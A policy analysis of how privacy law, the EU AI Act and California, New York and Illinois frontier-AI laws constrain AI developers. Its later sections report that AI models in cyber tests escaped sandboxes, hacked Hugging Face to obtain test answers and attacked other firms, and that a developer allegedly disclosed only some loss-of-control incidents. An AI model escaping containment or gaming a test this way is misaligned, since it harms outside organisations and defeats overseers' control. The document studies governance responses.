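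Developers have not rebuilt their training around privacy law either. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, announced the changes it had obtained from the ten developers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The changes were clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards, though some were still only promises. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO also said current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with British data protection law. After two years of scrutiny, the regulator was asking ministers and industry to help make training compatible with the law.

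### Leverage or lost time?

Supporters of strict rules can take the delays as a sign that the law has force, because companies don't give up sales without a reason. Regulators also have leverage while a product awaits approval, as they did during Meta's year-long pause. Věra Jourová, the European commissioner who led work on the GDPR, accepted that products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" if Europeans could then be sure that the products were good for people, according to CEPA, an American think tank.

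Critics see the same months of delay as a loss. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that GovAI researcher John Lidiard wants policymakers to weigh the risk of late access when they design AI rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that overly strict national rules could deny citizens the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. Companies might also leave a market of Britain's size rather than comply.

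Both readings fit the evidence, but the critics' point about global risk matters more to anyone worried about severe harms. Europe's 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus gave people outside Europe no extra protection, because the model was already on sale in the United States. A worldwide delay would have allowed more time for testing, but privacy regulators were not seeking one, so it would be unfair to call the GDPR a failure for not producing it.

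Europeans have lost fairly little so far, because the best models rarely came late. The pressure on developers may also weaken. As of July 2026, the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to make data rules more workable for AI development, partly in response to complaints like these.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's newer AI Act had delayed any release. The test was early, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and regulators could not enforce them until a year later, after the period the study covers.

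## The EU AI Act: rules for frontier models as a condition of selling in Europe

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models address severe risks much more directly than privacy law does. The GDPR lets regulators oversee the personal data in a training set, while the AI Act lets them ask whether the finished model could help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power company's network, and what its developer has done to reduce that risk.

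### Who has to comply

The duties fall on the "provider" of a model. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 101*). *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of where it is headquartered.

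The strictest duties apply only to a *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. A model normally qualifies once its training has used 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes this threshold as a stand-in for capability, on the assumption that the models that need the most computing are the most likely to be dangerous.

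Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule. They allow about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) multiplied by each token (a fragment of a word in the training text). A developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would need

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

operations, which is just over the threshold. The developer can do this sum before training starts, so it knows in advance which duties to expect. The threshold is a rougher guide to danger, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing. The European Commission can therefore add a model below the threshold to the category, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

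### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and other security breaches, report serious incidents to regulators, and test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might. The risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of human control over AI. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious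 incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires incident reports "without undue delay", and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These articles don't specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The separate General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in some of the detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Christoph explains that under the safety chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, evaluates its model before release, and sends regulators a Model Report with the results. The developer also reports incidents, with shorter deadlines for more severe ones.

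The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the Code. Signatories can show that they meet these duties by pointing to the Code, while Meta has to work out its own method and persuade the regulator that it is adequate. The Commission also has to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing has a drawback, because a signatory has put in writing exactly what the regulator should check.

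Much of what the Act requires of frontier developers is paperwork, but the duty to reduce risks could affect the model itself. If tests show that a model gives real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus, the developer could remove some virology papers from the training data or add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Either might satisfy Article 55, and the filter is usually cheaper. A developer might also add a filter to protect its reputation outside Europe, so a filter used worldwide would be poor evidence of the Act's influence.

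### Four powers and a maximum fine

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高雅, 2026), a Chinese business news report, matches those powers to four articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | First requests in August; further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by October |
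| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for providers with worldwide turnover above €500 million in the preceding financial year, 3% of that turnover. The Commission has to find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, because the grounds listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer and refusing access to a model.

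For OpenAI, whose revenue in 2025 press reports put at about $13 billion, the maximum in 2026 would be

0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million.

A fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026, so the maximum rises as the company grows.

Having to withdraw a model from the EU could cost a company more than the maximum fine. If a tenth of OpenAI's sales came from the EU (an invented figure), losing that market would cost it $1.3 billion a year, more than three times the fine. But withdrawal would also take the product away from European businesses that depend on it, so the threat is hard to carry out. When a journalist raised OpenAI's incidents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German report on the briefing, notes that the Commission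 had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

### The first requests, and the people who read the answers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found supervision very cooperative before the requests. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that they covered security, access for independent testers and monitoring of models after release. The Commission separately pressed developers that had not published summaries of their training data.

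These requests for information are a mild use of the AI Office's power. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the Office has relied mainly on technical talks with developers and planned to use its formal powers only where the talks fell short. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests a necessary first step but said they were not enough to enforce the law.

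The AI Office has few people available to do more enforcement. In July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research and advocacy group, put the number working on enforcement at about 35. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The figures differ because the sources count different teams. The safety team has roughly one official for each company that received requests.

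Touzet recommends concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. The Commission has also proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. An advocacy group could reasonably lobby for funding for the extra staff, since requesting technical documents is only useful if someone competent reads them.

Outsiders can also bring evidence to the AI Office. It has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Anyone can use a third tool to complain about AI systems the office supervises, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model.

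### What the Hugging Face incident exposed

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

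Anthropic later reported that its Claude model had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

The harm in these cases came from tests inside the laboratory, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers such tests. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. The Act also exempts research.

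Suppose a developer sells model A in Europe and keeps a stronger model, B, in its laboratory. If A does damage during a test, the Commission can argue that the developer failed in its duties for a product on the European market. If B does the damage and the developer never sells it in Europe, it isn't clear that the developer is B's "provider", and there would be nothing to withdraw from sale. If the developer releases B in Europe a year later, the Commission could ask how it assessed the risks during training, but that would be too late to prevent the accident.

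The Hugging Face case involved OpenAI's flagship model and an unreleased one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but that this duty may not cover future incidents. Unreleased models may also run with fewer safeguards than those on sale.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees another weakness in the power to restrict sales. A developer can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and switched to another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code, since OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Regulators could also specify what they may demand, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has solved the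 safety problem.

The Commission has started to test its reach. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the summer's incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked, among other things, whether the models had hit any organisation in the EU.

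On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the Commission succeeds with that argument, a condition of selling in Europe will apply to research inside Californian laboratories. If it fails, advocates who want rules on internal testing will have to seek them in a developer's home jurisdiction or ask the EU to amend the law.

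### What developers have done differently

The clearest change so far, though small, is that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The Act requires such disclosure. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

OpenAI's reporting record is mixed. In May 2026 its models had escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Act required a report, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit one. The same duty applied in July, but by late that month Hugging Face had already made its break-in public and the Commission was days away from being able to impose fines. Either could explain why OpenAI reported the second incident, and the two cases aren't enough to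 tell which mattered more. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, still complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

The Act's influence is harder to find in developers' safety frameworks. Sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, more than a year before the final Code appeared in July 2025, so the existence of a framework is weak evidence of the Act's influence. A change in a framework's content would be better evidence. For example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code named it as a risk that developers must assess. The timing suggests the Code had an influence, but the company had been researching manipulation for some time and may have added it anyway.

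The Model Reports would be more informative because they describe particular models and tests, but developers send them to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a developer ran a test it would otherwise have skipped, let alone whether it trained a model differently because of the Code. No public evidence yet links the Code to a change in how a frontier developer trained a model.

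### Has the Act spread?

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies worldwide and found that 47% of those that cite the AI Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). This is the statistic most often quoted as evidence of a Brussels effect.

The percentage applies to a small group. Only 13% of the companies have a formal framework for governing their use of AI, and 53% of those refer to the Act. Multiplying through gives

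2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96 companies,

or about 3% of the sample. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 2,973 companies are outside the EU in the first place. If it were three-quarters, companies outside the EU would be citing the Act less often than their numbers would suggest.

Companies headquartered outside the EU may still have to follow the Act. Hajdari says these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but also explains that it covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. A Swiss bank or an American software company with European customers may cite the Act simply because it has to comply.

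Citing a law is weak evidence that a company has changed its conduct, because it is easy to add a sentence about the Act to an annual report, and companies that write detailed reports probably mention more laws of every kind. The foundation found that companies citing the Act tend to have a clear AI plan and board oversight, but they may have had both already. Checks on what the AI does are much rarer, and only 12.4% of companies worldwide require a person to review individual AI decisions. Most companies in the sample use AI rather than develop it, so their disclosures provide little information about frontier developers.

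There is even less evidence that governments have copied the Act. In a survey of national laws, apparently written in 2025, CEPA found that Peru had followed the European model and that Canada and Brazil had drafted similar laws but had not finished them. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Singapore had all chosen lighter rules. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but it has close legal ties to the EU.

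South Korea's AI law, passed in December 2024, is at most a partial copy of the Act. It shares some of the Act's language about risk and transparency but lacks most of its enforcement. It requires no outside audit before launch, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The maximum fine for a model provider under the EU Act is at least roughly 700 times that.

CEPA suggests several reasons why other countries have been slow to adopt similar laws. The Act is complicated, and companies have to pay for much of the compliance work before they can sell anything. Many governments also expect AI to do more good than harm. A serious accident could change their minds, and CEPA thought politicians might then copy the EU's ready-made text. Its survey predates the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't show whether this has started to happen.

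Christoph thinks the Act's influence is more likely to spread through its paperwork. A team preparing a Model Report for the AI Office can write it so that regulators in Tokyo and Canberra can read it too. If the EU sets a common format for stating which version of a model the testers examined, what access they had and which dangers they looked for, developers may save money by using it everywhere. This would be Bradford's de facto effect applied to documents. The format would be most useful to countries that import AI and can't afford to repeat the tests. Without it, each government may design its own template, and the same team would have to prepare a separate report for each. The format would spread only safety information, though, and foreign regulators would need their own powers to act on it.

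It would not necessarily be good for other countries to copy the Act, either. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expected the Act to spread but worried that its weaknesses would spread with it. Their concern was fundamental rights, which they considered a poor fit for product safety law. The uncertainty over internal testing has a similar source, and a country that copied the Act today would copy that uncertainty too.

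### Pressure from Washington, and the postponed rules

The US government has objected to the EU's digital rules in general, and its threats make any large fine on an American company riskier for the EU. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

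Researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission that month, urging it to use its new AI powers anyway. Touzet, whose organisation helped to write the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months later the Commission had asked many questions but imposed no penalties. This is consistent with a new regulator building a case in the normal way, but also with one that fears retaliation.

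The EU has already postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applications, were due to take effect in August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, effective from December 2026.

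American pressure was only one possible reason for the delay. European companies had also lobbied for it, and the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. Many national governments were unprepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement.

The duties for frontier models remained in place after these changes. The AI Office enforces them centrally, so they depend less on 27 national authorities. They affect far fewer European companies than the high-risk rules do, so they have fewer opponents inside the EU, but nearly every large fine would fall on an American company.

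The postponement makes it harder, for now, to judge whether the Act will spread. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected some of the high-risk rules to do so. Until at least December 2027, however, companies don't have to decide whether to build the products covered by those rules to one standard for all markets or to a separate one for the EU.

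## California, New York and Illinois: state law for frontier developers

If European law turns out not to cover tests inside a laboratory, advocates can turn next to the state where the laboratory is located. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate frontier developers, which went further than the EU's AI Act. A milder California law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws.

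### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and cost at least $100 million in computing. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely (a "kill switch") and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislative database, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

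*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found this too burdensome at the time.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Other critics objected that a fixed threshold could go out of date, so that the law would cover routine work but miss smaller models that reached dangerous abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

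Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that it ignored small models, which could be "equally or even more dangerous", as quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The law he eventually signed addressed only the first objection.

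Newsom also commissioned a report from a group of academics, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies tell them.

### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Industry lobbying had weakened the bill by then, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In July 2025, for example, legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible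 Innovation, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any major change within 30 days. The framework must explain how the company protects the weights of its unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it governs its own use of those models, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to another National Law Review article. SB 53 therefore clearly applies to models that are never sold, whereas the EU's authority over such models is in doubt.

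California requires all frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* counts a company's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. This gives legal force to the kind of promise companies made voluntarily in Seoul. It also gives them a reason to make vaguer commitments, which are harder to break.

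### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Early versions would have required outside evaluations and stopped developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul's final version contained neither provision and used California's thresholds. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which legislators elsewhere converged on SB 53 once industry had shown that it could tolerate the law. This resembles Vogel's California effect, except that legislatures rather than companies are copying the standard.

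Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own standards. An audit can therefore reveal that a developer broke its standards, but a developer with weak standards could pass every year. Auditors can also face penalties themselves, and CSIS worries that small research groups might decide the work isn't worth the risk.

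| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Heaviest duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety framework, summaries of internal risks, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, risk assessment | Safety framework, yearly outside audit, whistleblower protection |
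| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Accounts differ: 72 hours or 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 |

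The New York penalties and start date come from the governor's announcement of the signing. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the year each duty begins. The Illinois incident-reporting deadline is unresolved because CSIS gives 15 days, while Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* gives 72 hours.

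### Do headquarters matter?

For most legal purposes, it matters little which state a developer is based in, because a state can regulate any company that does business there. A San Francisco developer with customers in Chicago has to follow Illinois law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to offer their models nationwide, and calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard.

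American courts have allowed states much of this influence. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the animals. The Constitution still limits a state's power over out-of-state conduct, but a heavy burden on producers elsewhere isn't enough by itself to defeat a rule about what companies may sell.

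States without a frontier developer have also used their investigative powers. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a separate subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's location gave California an additional power over the company, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and states supervise the assets of charities. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board in a letter that the plan "is subject to review", because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California (Kelley Drye, *Too Much Chatter*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the plan only after OpenAI signed a binding agreement.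 The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. OpenAI had already created a safety committee in 2024, so the agreement partly made an existing arrangement harder to abolish.

Political closeness to developers can work against advocates. The developers' staff vote in California, pay taxes there and have easy access to its politicians. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that moving would not exempt companies from the bill, because it applied to any company doing business in California. He was right about the law, but a governor can still fear losing jobs and tax revenue. Newsom's stated worries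 about innovation are consistent with that fear, though they don't show that OpenAI's warning persuaded him.

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. When Bonta announced the state's agreement with OpenAI that October, he listed a commitment to stay in California among the things he had won. OpenAI had apparently gotten something in return for staying. In late 2026, nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic still had their head offices in San Francisco, and no frontier developer appears to have left because of an AI safety law.

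Illinois, which has no frontier developer of its own, passed the audit requirement that California had dropped. Timing may explain this difference as well as distance from the companies does. New York also dropped the requirement, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups opposed it. The Illinois result alone therefore doesn't show that advocates should choose states where the companies have fewer allies.

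### Where the EU goes further

CSIS compared nine frameworks. Six are state bills, including SB 1047 and proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the other three are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine include the same four measures: developers write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess whether a model has dangerous abilities, and take steps to reduce the risks.

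The frameworks differ more in which models and dangers they cover. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations excludes many models that fall under the EU's stricter duties. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimates that three models exceed 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more fall between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. This is probably an undercount, because outsiders can't estimate the training compute of models whose developers publish little. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently considers itself covered.

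An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose that legislators include smaller developers, a weaker version of the European Commission's power to add smaller models. The final version left this provision out.

All the current state bills cover biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over AI, and EU rules add large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The states generally define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas under EU rules a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident.

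CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains the resemblance between the American and European rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold while the EU was still negotiating its rules for these models. Many of the same people then worked on several texts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported SB 1047 and afterwards led a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the California report. This is encouraging for an advocacy group, since expertise and draft wording from one venue can be reused in another even if neither legislature is imitating the other.

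### What developers were already doing

CSIS observes that the laws that passed were those that stayed close to industry practice. Leading developers made their Seoul promises 16 months before Newsom signed SB 53. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said it already followed many of the practices in the law. So although the framework is good evidence that SB 53 led to new documentation, it is poor evidence that the law changed how Anthropic makes models.

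Practice among the other companies was uneven, so a law could make more difference there. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for abilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism. When SaferAI rated companies' risk management, the highest score was 34%. SB 53 requires weaker performers to publish what they do, but sets no minimum score. A developer may also rewrite its framework, even to weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

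The quarterly summaries of internal risks and the legal protection for whistleblowers are more clearly new duties. Either could lead managers to look harder at a risky experiment, but the summaries go to the state and outsiders can't read them. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. There is no public evidence yet that a developer delayed a release or trained a model differently because of SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by early December 2026.

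### The incident SB 53 missed

Pho reports that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, although it began in an internal test at a Californian company and looked like the kind of accident the law was for. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but with an exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

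OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office in Brussels. A company's home government can therefore learn less than a distant one if it defines reportable incidents more narrowly. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted his original bill. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

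Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and for public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Both legal grounds are decades older than SB 53, and Bonta has apparently not yet brought a case under SB 53.

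The complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. If that is right, investigators have obtained information that neither SB 53's reporting duty nor OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had made public. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

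The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. But in earlier consumer cases California courts have counted violations by the number of people a company misled. With a million misled users, an invented figure, the same formula gives $5 billion. A judge would have wide discretion to award less.

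Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and wants court orders requiring it to change its practices. Such an order could alter how a frontier developer runs its internal tests, a deeper change than any SB 53 is known to have produced. The changes OpenAI has announced so far can't be attributed to the lawsuit. The company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring in a report on 26 August, before Bonta opened his formal investigation. By then, public embarrassment and a letter from a coalition of states had given it other reasons to act.

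### The federal threat

A president alone can't override a valid state law. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue a state or withhold some funding, but overriding the law takes an act of Congress, a federal rule that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, then dropped it. The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit these laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed steering AI funding away from states with burdensome rules and having the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, examine whether state laws interfered with its work. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to the FCC's inquiry that December (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*,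 2025).

The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that created a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. One of its legal theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The pork ruling makes that argument harder to win. The task force has apparently not yet sued over any of the three frontier laws, and all three remained law in early December 2026.

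In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules. Several drafts followed. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had passed neither by early December.

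Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after that, though they think a federal standard is possible.

Preemption wouldn't necessarily waste the states' work. The Obernolte–Trahan draft takes its main safety duties from the state laws, so advocates who helped write SB 53 may have shaped a federal bill without lobbying Congress. Illinois has more to lose because its audits don't begin until January 2028, so a three-year preemption that took effect in 2027 could suspend them before the first one. Bonta's lawsuit would probably be safer from preemption, because it relies on general laws against deception and nuisance that apply to every business in California.

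## Washington: the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

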